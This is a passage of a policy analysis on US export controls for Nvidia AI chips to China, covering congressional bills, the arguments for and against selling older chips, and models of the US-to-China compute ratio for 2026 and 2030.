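- **Jim Banks of Indiana** accused him of inconsistency. He asked why Nvidia had reportedly spent $5 million lobbying against his GAIN AI Act, which would have put American customers first. Huang replied that he did not know the details of the bill.
- **Katie Britt of Alabama** asked whether he was advocating sales to China. Huang answered that previous generations should compete around the world and that the matter was "more nuanced" than yes or no. Britt called it "totally unacceptable" to want the product in adversaries' hands.
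- **Kevin Cramer of North Dakota** rejected the argument that foreign sales help to pay for the American military through taxes. He asked whether the United States should also sell China nuclear missiles and F-47 fighters. Huang said it should not, but that older chips were "far inferior" to those in the United States.
- **Bernie Moreno of Ohio** asked whether the Pentagon should review the most advanced chips and allow foreign sales only once it had decided that they were old. Huang said he would comply with any policy, and that there were always trade-offs.

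Moreno's idea is the only one of the four that resembles a moving limit. It would replace a fixed delay with a judgement by officials, who could consider what a chip can do as well as its age. Nvidia and Chinese buyers would then have no date to plan around. Cramer's comparison of chips to missiles is imperfect because Chinese companies would use most of the chips commercially. His underlying objection, that the technology would help China compete with the United States, does not depend on that comparison.

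That day, a White House spokesman took a position close to Huang's first principle. He told Newsweek that America's most advanced chips must go to American companies, Mollman and Feldman report, but he did not rule out sales of less advanced chips.

### The bills in Congress

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to fill American orders before selling to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House, according to Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026). Banks had also introduced the same text as a separate bill on 6 November 2025, while its place in the defence bill was undecided, with Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer among its Democratic supporters, MeriTalk reported.

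The GAIN AI bill would have let newer chips go to China as American demand for them fell. Chinese buyers would have had to wait for Blackwell chips as long as Americans were queueing for them. Once Americans had moved on to Rubin and the queue for Blackwell had shortened, the bill would no longer have blocked sales to China, though sellers would still have needed a licence. The January 2026 rule keeps the bill's main idea by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders.

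The AI Overwatch Act is closer to a fixed threshold. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for its version, which would ban Blackwell sales for two years. Warren described the Senate version as a "re-work" of GAIN AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). She and Banks introduced it with four colleagues on 30 April. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) divides data centre chips into two tiers.

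BIS would have to refuse every licence for a "restricted" chip. A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 21. The H200 is just below the density limit, at 19.4. A chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 is also restricted if it exceeds the older, much lower licensing thresholds.

The April text would therefore catch the B30A in several ways. The chip's TPP of 30,000 is too high. If Nvidia disabled FP4 to lower the TPP to 20,000, the density would still be too high, at about 25, assuming a die the size of the H100's. Nvidia would also be marketing the chip after the cut-off date. That date matters most for a ratchet, because it stops Nvidia from designing new chips to fit under a limit meant for old ones.

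The H200 and H20 would fall into the "covered" tier. BIS could license them, but only after giving Congress at least 30 days' notice and certifying several things about each sale. One is that the sale will not adversely affect the US advantage in total installed computing power. Almost any sizeable sale would fail a strict reading of this test, since every chip shipped to China reduces that advantage a little. Much would depend on how BIS interpreted "adversely".

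The notice period alone is a weak check. Khawam explains that Congress borrowed it from the law on arms sales. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales under that law, and none has ultimately succeeded, because a president can veto them. The main effect is publicity, which makes a controversial sale politically harder.

The April text also cancels existing licences and freezes new ones until 14 days after the administration sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", which gives officials a reason to write the strategy quickly. But BIS could not change the performance limits until 24 months after the strategy was submitted. Any change would also need a majority vote of the agencies that oversee exports and a finding that it would not harm national security. The limits therefore could not start to rise before the end of 2028.

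By July, Senator Jim Banks had got the bill into the Senate's defence package with a shorter, 18-month ban on the most advanced chips (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing objected to the bill and two companion measures, one that would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips and another that would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). As of 4 December, all three were on course to be included in the final defence bill, but congressional leaders had not published its text.

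If the 18 months run from enactment in December 2026, the ban would end in about June 2028, before the earliest date in Trump's timetable. The bill would prevent Trump or Lutnick from approving Blackwell early as part of a trade deal, but it would not stop them from allowing newer chips over time at the pace Trump has described. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes it as writing Trump's own prohibition into law.

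Khawam sees the opposite danger, that a statutory ban designed for the threats at the time it passes can persist through inertia after those threats have changed. He suggests letting Congress review proposed sales of frontier chips too, instead of banning them outright. That would be more flexible, but it depends on the administration taking congressional objections seriously, which the bill's sponsors have little reason to expect.

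### The arguments over selling older chips

Advocates of a moving limit argue that older chips are far inferior to newer ones, that selling them keeps Chinese developers on American technology, and that refusing to sell them helps Chinese chipmakers.

Huang's claim that the chips are inferior is true of a single chip compared with American ones, but such a chip can still be the best in China. Chris McGuire, the former US official, answers that a buyer can link many weaker chips into a data centre capable of training the most advanced models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, he estimated in December 2025 that sales of three million H200s would at least triple the computing power China could add in the following year.

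Linking weaker chips is expensive, and a volume cap can limit how many China gets. The cap matters more, because a government or a large internet company can afford the extra expense. An H200 cluster costs 50 to 70 per cent more than a B300 cluster with the same FP8 performance. A two-year delay would keep the extra cost of the chips alone in roughly the same range, 40 to 85 per cent, for as long as the rule lasted. Old chips are therefore a serious handicap only if the delay is long or China gets few of them.

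The argument about dependence is mainly about software. Developers program Nvidia chips through CUDA, Nvidia's platform, which has many libraries and tools. Huawei has an alternative called CANN. Switching between them is slow and costly, so ITIF argues that developers who leave CUDA may not come back. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly argued that Chinese AI systems running on American chips give Washington leverage.

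Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, objects that Beijing does not want to depend on foreign chips permanently and buys them to learn from them. Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, likewise told state media in January 2026 that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better", Khawam reports.

Sacks's side can reply that engineers choose their own tools and that those used to CUDA will stay with it whatever the government urges. This is partly right, since Chinese companies have kept trying to buy Nvidia chips against official advice. But Beijing decides how many they may import, and by early 2026 it was reportedly making them buy domestic chips alongside H200s, which keeps engineers working on both platforms. Washington also loses its leverage once it uses it. When it halted H20 sales in April 2025, it gave Chinese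 firms a strong reason to prepare for the next cut-off.

These first two arguments conflict, because selling old chips is safest if China gets few of them, but a small number can't keep a whole industry on CUDA. About 50,000 H200s spread across several internet companies would do little to keep the industry dependent on it. Three million might do a great deal, but that would also be the outcome McGuire fears. Huang and ITIF have not said what volume would satisfy both aims.

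Huang told the senators that Nvidia's share of China's market had fallen from 95 per cent to "practically zero" in three or four years. He had complained in 2025 that "we have conceded essentially the entire market to them", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Huang Says U.S. Risks Trailing China in AI Without Energy Reforms*. ITIF argues that the controls gave Huawei customers it could not have won in open competition, and revenue to improve its chips. Sales to China would bring that money to Nvidia's research budget instead.

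The main weakness here, as with the B30A, is that Nvidia's return would take no revenue from Huawei as long as Chinese factories cannot meet demand. ITIF also cites Beijing's September 2025 ban on Nvidia purchases, which came soon after the US had allowed H20 sales again, as proof that American bans were serving Chinese goals. The ban equally shows that American permission is not enough to reopen the market, because Beijing can still block purchases.

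ITIF's case is somewhat stronger over the long term, because Chinese factories will not always be short of capacity, and a chipmaker whose customers have no alternative can keep selling while it fixes its software. But Nvidia's licensed sales of $2.4 billion in its latest quarter were only about 2 per cent of its data centre revenue, so losing them would hardly slow its research.

Critics add that extra chips would strengthen Chinese companies abroad. David Feith, who served on Trump's National Security Council until 2025, told the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in June that chip sales help China compete with the United States in third markets. McGuire also expects that, with enough chips, China could build data centres around the world and offer them as an alternative to American cloud services. Huang wants the world's AI to run on American technology, but a Chinese-owned data centre in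 Africa full of H200s would do that while the customers and their data went to a Chinese company.

### The Chinese debate over buying

Chinese commentators have also argued over these chips. Wang and Delach collected their arguments from state media and commentary close to policymakers.

The case for buying is that Chinese AI companies have engineers and ideas but too little computing power. The state-run *People's Daily* conceded as much in July 2025, when it published an interview saying that the Nvidia chip available to China was inadequate for training models with trillions of weights. (Wang and Delach identify the chip as the H200, but the H20 was the one approved for China at that time.) At a meeting in Beijing in January 2026, Alibaba's leading AI scientist put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20 per cent at most. He gave the shortage of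 computing power as the main reason, according to Khawam.

Opponents of buying Nvidia's chips worry first about supply, because Washington can withdraw a chip after companies have built systems around it, as it did with the H20. A commentary in the *Economic Daily* in December 2025 argued that a temporary loosening could not restore trust. Other writers fear that Nvidia would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just as those firms need large orders and feedback from users. The *People's Daily* also warned that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in its customers.

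Chinese commentators' fears that Nvidia chips will hold back domestic firms and deepen reliance on CUDA lend some support to Sacks's theory, and so to the American case for selling. But the same fears explain why Beijing limits imports, which has given the theory little chance to work.

China has also objected on security grounds. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied. The American bill on location tracking could make this suspicion harder to dispel, because it would require the kind of monitoring that Chinese state media warned about.

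Beijing's policy has been a compromise. In early 2026 it authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200s, while considering a quota of domestic chips for each order. It has also supported its own chipmakers with up to $70 billion. McGuire thinks the import restrictions are almost certainly a negotiating tactic, and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations warned in December 2025 that China might refuse the H200 and then ask for Blackwell.

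A published timetable would change that bargaining. It would partly address the complaint about unpredictable supply, if Chinese companies believed a future president would keep to it. It would also give Beijing a reason to wait, because China could refuse one generation of chips and still expect a better one.

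## From chips sold to a national compute ratio

Export rules set which chips China may buy, but its total computing power also depends on how many it gets. Analysts compare the two countries using a compute ratio, US AI computing power divided by China's. For chips added in 2026, Adamson and colleagues forecast a ratio of 31 to 1 if China got no American chips, and 4 to 1 in the mildest of their scenarios for B30A sales. The White House then refused to allow B30A sales, and Beijing held back the H200. Estimates from late 2026 imply a ratio between roughly 10 to 1 and 17 to 1, depending mostly on how many chips smugglers delivered.

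### How to calculate the ratio

The calculation for a single year starts with every AI chip that American companies design, wherever the factory is. Some of these chips go to China, and American buyers take a share of the rest. China adds its own output and whatever it imports or smuggles in:

ratio = US share × (US-designed output − chips diverted from other buyers) ÷ (Chinese output + Chinese imports)

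Adding up different chips requires a common unit. Adamson and colleagues convert every chip into B300-equivalents by TPP, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed. The B300's TPP reflects its FP4 speed, and Huawei's Ascend 910C doesn't support FP4, so switching from TPP to 8-bit speed lowers the forecast US lead by about a third.

The forecast ratio of 31 to 1 compares the chips added in one year. For all the chips in place, Adamson and colleagues put the US lead at only fivefold in October 2025. That matches *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a dataset of 500 systems in which the United States had about 75 per cent of total performance and China 15 per cent.

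Sales are growing so fast that new chips soon make up most of the total computing power sold. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth were steady at that rate, the latest year's chips would make up 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold (1 − 1 ÷ 2.5).

A chip can also be owned in one country, located in another and used from a third. If ByteDance rents B300s from a Malaysian company, those chips are included in China's total when chips are counted by user, but not when they are counted by owner or location. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner, although most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

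### The forecast for 2026

Adamson and colleagues reached their American figure by extending a trend. From Nvidia's revenue, they estimated that it would make 2.31 million B300-equivalents in 2025, bringing its installed stock to 3.34 million. They assumed this stock would grow 2.3-fold in 2026, to 7.68 million, so Nvidia would make 4.34 million that year. Nvidia was using about 63 per cent of TSMC's capacity for the packaging that almost all American AI chips need. Dividing 4.34 million by 0.63 to include Google, Amazon, AMD and others gives 6.89 million.

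For China they had two forecasts of Huawei's output, 62,000 B300-equivalents from SemiAnalysis and 160,000 from Bloomberg. They took the average and added half as much again for other Chinese designers, which gives 167,000. They also assumed that American buyers get 75 per cent of the chips that don't go to China. With no exports:

0.75 × 6.89 million ÷ 0.167 million ≈ 31

If China also buys 26 per cent of Nvidia's planned output:

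0.75 × 6.89 million ÷ (0.167 million + 0.26 × 4.34 million) ≈ 4.0

The 26 per cent is the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls. A higher figure, 45 per cent, is based on the assumption that Chinese companies would stockpile chips as they stockpiled chipmaking equipment in 2024. Several equipment suppliers got well over 40 per cent of their revenue from China that year.

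The result also depends on supply, which is elastic if factories can make extra chips for China without cutting anyone else's order. If supply is inelastic, every chip for China means one fewer for other buyers, and American buyers lose three chips for every four that China gets. Adamson and colleagues treat a loss of cloud customers the same way, since American clouds will buy fewer chips if Chinese companies stop renting from them once they have their own.

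| Scenario for 2026 | American chips China gets (B300-equivalents) | Ratio, elastic supply | Ratio, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, 4% of US output smuggled | 276,000 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.13 million | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.95 million | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| China buys 45% of all planned US output | 3.10 million | 1.6 | 0.9 (China leads by 1.1 to 1) |

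Adamson and colleagues describe the elastic case in the last row as sales of 31 per cent of planned output, but a ratio of 1.6 requires sales of 45 per cent. The 31 per cent is China's share of output after factories have expanded to meet its orders.

Supply elasticity has little effect on the ratio until sales are large. If Nvidia sells 26 per cent of its output to China, the ratio falls from 31 to 4.0 even if American buyers lose no chips, and only slightly further, to 3.3, if supply is inelastic. China starts with so few chips that its gain changes the ratio far more than the American loss does.

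Supply in 2026 seems to have been closer to inelastic. Epoch AI reports that memory is so scarce and expensive that Nvidia is cutting the memory specifications of its flagship chip for 2027. Officials also have to judge elasticity when they apply the January 2026 rule's test for diverted American supply. IFP has since proposed a method for doing so, including questions BIS could ask applicants and chipmakers about their private supply data.

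The forecast with no exports is sensitive to error because it divides by a small and uncertain number. The two estimates of Huawei's output give ratios from 22 to 56. With sales of 26 per cent, the range is only 3.8 to 4.2, because imports then make up most of China's additions. The first chips exported lower the ratio most, because they are added to a small total. China would halve the ratio by importing as much as it makes, which is 167,000 B300-equivalents. That equals about 330,000 B30As or 630,000 H200s, and roughly that many H200s are reportedly stored in Hong Kong.

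Adamson and colleagues favour tight controls, and their main comparison may overstate the damage from B30A sales because it compares them with a year with no smuggling. Yet they estimated, from a think-tank count of 140,000 smuggled chips, that China obtained 4 per cent of US output through smuggling in 2024. If smuggling had continued at that rate, B30A sales would have lowered the ratio from about 12 to 4, a large drop but much smaller than the drop from 31 in the main comparison.

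The drop in the US lead is smaller again for the total stock of installed chips. Their estimates imply that American buyers had about 4 million B300-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the US lead was fivefold, China had 0.8 million. Adding another year of chips raises the ratio to about 9.5 with no exports, or lowers it to about 4.4 with 26 per cent sales. On these numbers, a year of B30A sales would have kept the US lead near its 2025 level, while a year without exports would have almost doubled it.

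Adding exports to China's total may also overstate how much compute China gains. Phillips-Robins (2025) argued in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that if sales stayed in the low hundreds of thousands of chips, many would replace ones that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or rented. This matters less for sales in the millions, which would far exceed what smugglers could deliver.

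### The same forecast for the H200

In December 2025 IFP repeated the exercise for the H200, with separate results for 8-bit (FP8) and 4-bit (FP4) arithmetic. With no exports or smuggling, the American-to-Chinese ratio for 2026 was 21 in FP8 and 49 in FP4. Both figures can be derived from the earlier forecast of 31. A B300 equals five Ascend 910Cs by TPP but only 3.3 in FP8, so Chinese output counts for 1.5 times as much and the ratio falls to 21. For FP4, IFP assumed that 70 per cent of new American computing power could use 4-bit arithmetic at three times the 8-bit speed. That multiplies the American total by 2.4 (0.7 × 3 + 0.3) and raises the ratio to about 49.

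IFP gives two ranges for H200 sales with no limit on volume, 1.3 to 4.0 and 2.1 to 6.7. It says both assume American companies use FP4, which cannot be right. FP4 helps American buyers most, so the lower range should be for FP8.

IFP's assumptions support this reading. In the mildest scenario, China spends what it would have spent on B30As but gets 70 per cent as much computing power, or 0.79 million B300-equivalents. It makes another 0.25 million and smuggles in 0.28 million. American buyers acquire 5.17 million, so the American-to-Chinese ratio is about 3.9 in FP8. In FP4 the American total rises 2.4-fold, while only the smuggled Blackwells speed up on the Chinese side, and the ratio is about 6.6. The paper's summary merges the two ranges into 1.2 to 6.7, though the text puts the low end at 1.3.

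These ranges assume no limit on sales. Phillips-Robins argued that the number of chips matters far more than their type, and IFP's inputs support this. In FP8, with elastic supply and no smuggling, 200,000 H200s would lower the ratio from 21 to about 16, two million to 5, and three million to 3.6. Phillips-Robins also described IFP's result as a change in installed computing power, but IFP's model counts only chips made in 2026, so the effect on the installed total would be smaller.

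If factories are full, H200 sales to China take more computing power from other buyers than China gains. Counting dies alone, each H200 displaces half a B300 but gives China only 40 per cent of a B300's 8-bit speed. IFP makes a similar point about silicon wafers. It concludes that chipmakers would be less willing to divert capacity to the H200 than to the B30A, since Blackwells probably also earn more per wafer.

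### What happened in 2026

Both countries made far more computing power than the forecast assumed. The next table converts everything to millions of H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed.

| | Forecast, October 2025 | Estimates, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output | 11 | 23 |
| All US-designed output | 17 | 31 to 37 |
| Chinese output | 0.63 | 1.1 |
| Ratio before Chinese imports | 21 | 21 to 25 |

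Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, mainly Blackwell Ultra and Rubin. Total US-designed output is less certain. If Nvidia still has 63 per cent of it, the total is about 37 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also found that the world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, and the same growth from roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would add about 31 million. Google's chips have become a large part of the total. Its supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, twice as many as in the second.

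Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. Measured by TPP, that is about 230,000 B300s, well above both forecasts that Adamson and colleagues averaged. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's share of Chinese production at about 80 per cent, which implies a national total of 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) held Huawei back, as Adamson and colleagues expected, but Huawei found ways to make more chips anyway. According to Epoch AI's model, only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Most of the rest are older 910Cs with foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so part of this output will be hard to repeat. It acknowledges that its figure for smuggled memory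 is speculative.

Chris McGuire reached a similar result in *China's AI Chip Deficit* by assuming what he considered very aggressive growth at Huawei. He calculated that if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and two million in 2026, it would produce 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in the first year and 4 per cent in the second. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei did make 800,000 chips in 2025, and that its 2026 output will equal just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei therefore came close to McGuire's high case without gaining on Nvidia. Phillips-Robins cited public estimates that American firms would make at least 50 times as much computing power as Chinese ones in 2026, whereas the figures in the table imply 28 to 33 times.

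The gap is narrower in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. Epoch AI's chip counts and specifications imply that Huawei's 2026 output has 5 to 6 per cent of the bandwidth of Nvidia's. China is therefore somewhat less far behind in running models than in training them, although Huawei's weaker software probably offsets some of that advantage.

The forecast was furthest off on imports. Adamson and colleagues had expected Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips to be short-lived, but the limits were still in force more than a year later. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that American regulators required Chinese customers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. Nvidia wrote in its annual report that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market.

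Phillips-Robins had predicted a large announcement followed by slow deliveries, as with American chip sales to the Gulf states. Deliveries were slow. He had expected Washington to cause most of the delay, but BIS approved hundreds of thousands of H200s that Beijing then kept out.

China's higher output and its access to smuggled and rented chips may have made the limits easier to sustain than Adamson and colleagues expected. Their export scenarios are still useful estimates of what would happen if both governments allowed large sales, but that is less likely than they assumed.

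The licensed H200s that reached Chinese internet companies, perhaps 50,000, hardly change the ratio, but smuggling changes it more. The $11 billion of suspicious server trade that Nanos and colleagues found for 2026 would buy about 220,000 chips, or 0.5 million H100-equivalents if all were B300s. That would bring China's additions to about 1.65 million and the ratio to 14–17. If smugglers took 4 per cent of US-designed output, as in the forecast, the ratio would be about 10. The actual year therefore looks most like the forecast's smuggling scenario, with a ratio of 11–12. If the Hong Kong stockpile really held 600,000 H200s and Beijing released it, the ratio would fall from 14–17 to 10–12.

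### Chips in place and chips in use

Published estimates of the US lead in installed chips range from 5 to about 14, mainly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | US share | Chinese share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, March 2025 | Large systems, by country | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips by owner, without smuggled ones | over 70%, five companies only | just over 5% | about 14 |
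| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips since 2022, by where they ended up | 72% | about 10% | about 7 |

The second row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and the third from customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling explains much of the difference between them. Five per cent of a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents is 1 million. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in another 660,000 by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Together these make about 8 per cent of the world total. Epoch AI notes that its estimate is somewhat higher than those of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, and the Center for a New American Security, but that the three margins of error overlap.

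Smuggling can distort both sides of the ratio. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of smuggled chips. If an American company buys a chip and then sends it to China, the chip stays in the US total unless someone notices that it has left.

The customs figures also suggest that American buyers get more than the 75 per cent of chips sold outside China that Adamson and colleagues assumed. If 72 per cent of all chips went to the United States and 10 per cent to China, American buyers took 80 per cent of the chips sold outside China. Using that share would raise the original forecast only from 31 to 33.

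These estimates put US installed compute at roughly 9 to 11 times China's at the end of 2026. Epoch AI describes 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents as about a third of China's total, so China had about 2 million at the end of 2025. The United States had about 14.4 million if its share was 72 per cent. Adding the 2026 chips to these totals, with smuggling at either of the levels above, gives the range of 9 to 11. This is close to the range of 9 to 12 that Phillips-Robins and Tan gave in April, but higher than the customs-based ratio of 7. The lower customs-based ratio could mean that more chips reached China than the other estimates allow.

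National totals do not show how a country distributes its chips among data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A Chinese developer might have to link several sites to match the largest American training runs.

Nobody has a good figure for how much US cloud compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, but it is an anonymous repost and so a weak source. The upper bound is close to all the compute that American laboratories leave unused in the large American clouds, so it is a maximum, not a likely amount.

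Other evidence suggests a figure near the bottom of that range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the work Chinese AI companies do to estimate that they need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague of the author separately counted chips, including those in Western clouds, and got 2.7 million. The author admits to a good deal of guesswork and warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. If China had about 2 million H100-equivalents of its own at the end of 2025, either total implies only 0.7 or 0.8 million in rented chips. Counting 0.7 million as Chinese rather than American lowers the US-to-China ratio from about 7 for chips located in each country to about 5 for chips used by each. Strict enforcement of the November 2026 rule on rented chips would shrink the difference between these ratios without changing where the chips are located.

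## What a moving limit would mean for the ratio in 2030

If US rules let China buy newer chips each time Nvidia released better ones, the United States might add 5 to 12 times as much AI computing power as China in 2030, depending on how many chips China bought. If the limit stayed at the H200, the United States might add 12 to 17 times as much, and with no exports, about 20 times as much. These figures are illustrations from a simple model, not forecasts. They assume Chinese factories make a twentieth as much computing power as the United States adds. If Chinese factories made a fifth as much, the United States would add at most 5 times as much as China under any export rule.

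### Published projections

No published projection of the ratio under a moving limit appears to exist. The closest is *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, on two policy paths. On the transactional path, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large US cloud companies. On the strict path, the US government enforces its controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

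| Path | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030, weak Chinese chip production | Ratio in 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

US policy makes a much larger difference if Chinese production is weak (17 versus 5) than if it is strong (5 versus 3). Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely follow an inconsistent course between the two policy paths, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts in who has influence in the White House will keep it from committing to either.

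Neither path includes a performance limit that rises with Nvidia's releases. The transactional path would have a similar effect, since Chinese companies would get to use new American chips. However, Washington could cut off access to rented chips, which it could not do with exported ones. The ratios are not directly comparable with the estimate of 9 to 11 for chips in place at the end of 2026. Rhodium's totals could both include a chip in Texas that a Chinese company rents.

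China's industry ministry has a target of 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030 (one exaFLOPS is a million trillion operations per second), with $532 billion of planned investment over five years, according to Hart (2026), *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*. The report is from a small trade site, so its numbers may be unreliable. The target equals about 10 million H100s if the ministry counts 16-bit operations, or about 5 million if it counts 8-bit operations. The United States probably had about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and Epoch AI expects one American data centre, Meta's Hyperion, to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. A Chinese total of 10 million in 2030 would leave a much wider gap than most of Rhodium's scenarios unless American growth slowed sharply, so the target probably covers only part of China's AI computing power.

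The leading projects in each country can also be closer in computing power than the countries themselves. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a scenario in which China has 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power and puts two-thirds of it, 10 per cent of the world total, into one national project. The leading American project has 15 to 20 per cent of the world total, only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project, even though the United States as a whole is much further ahead.

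### A model of the chips added in 2030

Let the computing power that the United States adds in 2030 equal 1. China adds d from its own factories. It also spends m times as much as American buyers do, on clusters of imported chips. Those clusters cost k times as much as American ones for the same performance, so the money buys m ÷ k. The ratio of chips added in the year is:

ratio = 1 ÷ (d + m ÷ k)

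Start with d = 0.05 and m = 0.2. In 2025 prices, an H200 cluster costs about 1.5 times as much as a B300 cluster of equal speed in FP8, and a cluster of cut-down Blackwells about 1.24 times as much. Under a limit frozen at the H200, k starts at 1.5 in 2026 and grows as American buyers get better chips. At 40 per cent a year it reaches 1.5 × 1.4⁴, or about 5.8, in 2030. A moving limit keeps k at 1.5, which means that the exportable chip in 2030 is as close to the frontier as the H200 was to the B300. The result for the moving limit is then:

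1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.2 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 5.5

The table gives the other results, along with two lower levels of spending.

| Rule in 2030 | k | Ratio if m = 0.05 | Ratio if m = 0.1 | Ratio if m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No imports | – | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Limit frozen at the H200 | 5.8 | 17 | 15 | 12 |
| Moving limit | 1.5 | 12 | 8.6 | 5.5 |
| Cut-down version of the newest chip | 1.24 | 11 | 7.7 | 4.7 |

The assumed growth of 40 per cent a year matches a long-run trend in speed per dollar. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their release prices doubled every 5.03 years. Speed per dollar therefore grew by about 41 per cent a year (2^(1 ÷ 1.43 − 1 ÷ 5.03) ≈ 1.41).

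Epoch AI estimates a higher figure, 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. It counts speed multiplied by bit length, as the export rules do, so part of the growth comes from the introduction of FP4. Comparing the FP8 speed per dollar of the H100 and the GB300 gives a much lower figure, about 17 per cent. The next table shows the effect of each rate on the frozen limit.

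| Growth in frontier performance per dollar | k in 2030 | Ratio if m = 0.05 | Ratio if m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% a year (H100 to GB300, FP8) | 2.8 | 15 | 8.3 |
| 36% (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | 5.1 | 17 | 11 |
| 41% (Nvidia's 16-bit trend) | 6.0 | 17 | 12 |
| 49% (Epoch AI's central estimate) | 7.4 | 18 | 13 |
| 66% (high end of Epoch AI's interval) | 11 | 18 | 15 |

At growth rates above about 40 per cent, faster progress hardly changes the result, because the imported chips are so weak that they add little to China's total. A low rate matters more, because if FP8 speed per dollar keeps growing as slowly as it did from Hopper to Blackwell, a frozen limit would give the United States much less of an advantage than it would at the headline pace of chip progress.

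### How much China might spend

The value of 0.2 for m is on the high side. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), American AI firms spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. To reach 0.2, Chinese companies would have to return to their earlier share of spending and put all of it into clusters of imported chips. At the 2025 spending ratio, m could be at most 0.1.

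The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). A fifth of that is $134 billion, and a twentieth is about $34 billion. The Chinese investment plan that Hart reports comes to about $106 billion a year, or 16 per cent of the American figure, and it has to pay for Chinese chips too. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026 would come to less than $10 billion over a full year at the same rate.

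On the other hand, Chinese companies spend less partly because they cannot get the chips they want. China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, which Adamson and colleagues used for their mildest B30A scenario, would put m at about 0.27. For 2030, a range of 0.05 to 0.2 for m seems reasonable, with 0.1 as the central estimate. With m at 0.1, a moving limit gives a ratio of 8.6, compared with 15 for a frozen one.

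### How much China might make

In late 2026, Chinese output was 4 to 5 per cent of US additions, so 0.05 describes the present fairly well. Keeping d at 0.05 until 2030 would still require rapid growth, because Chinese output would have to grow as fast as US purchases. The computing power that chipmakers sell worldwide has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year.

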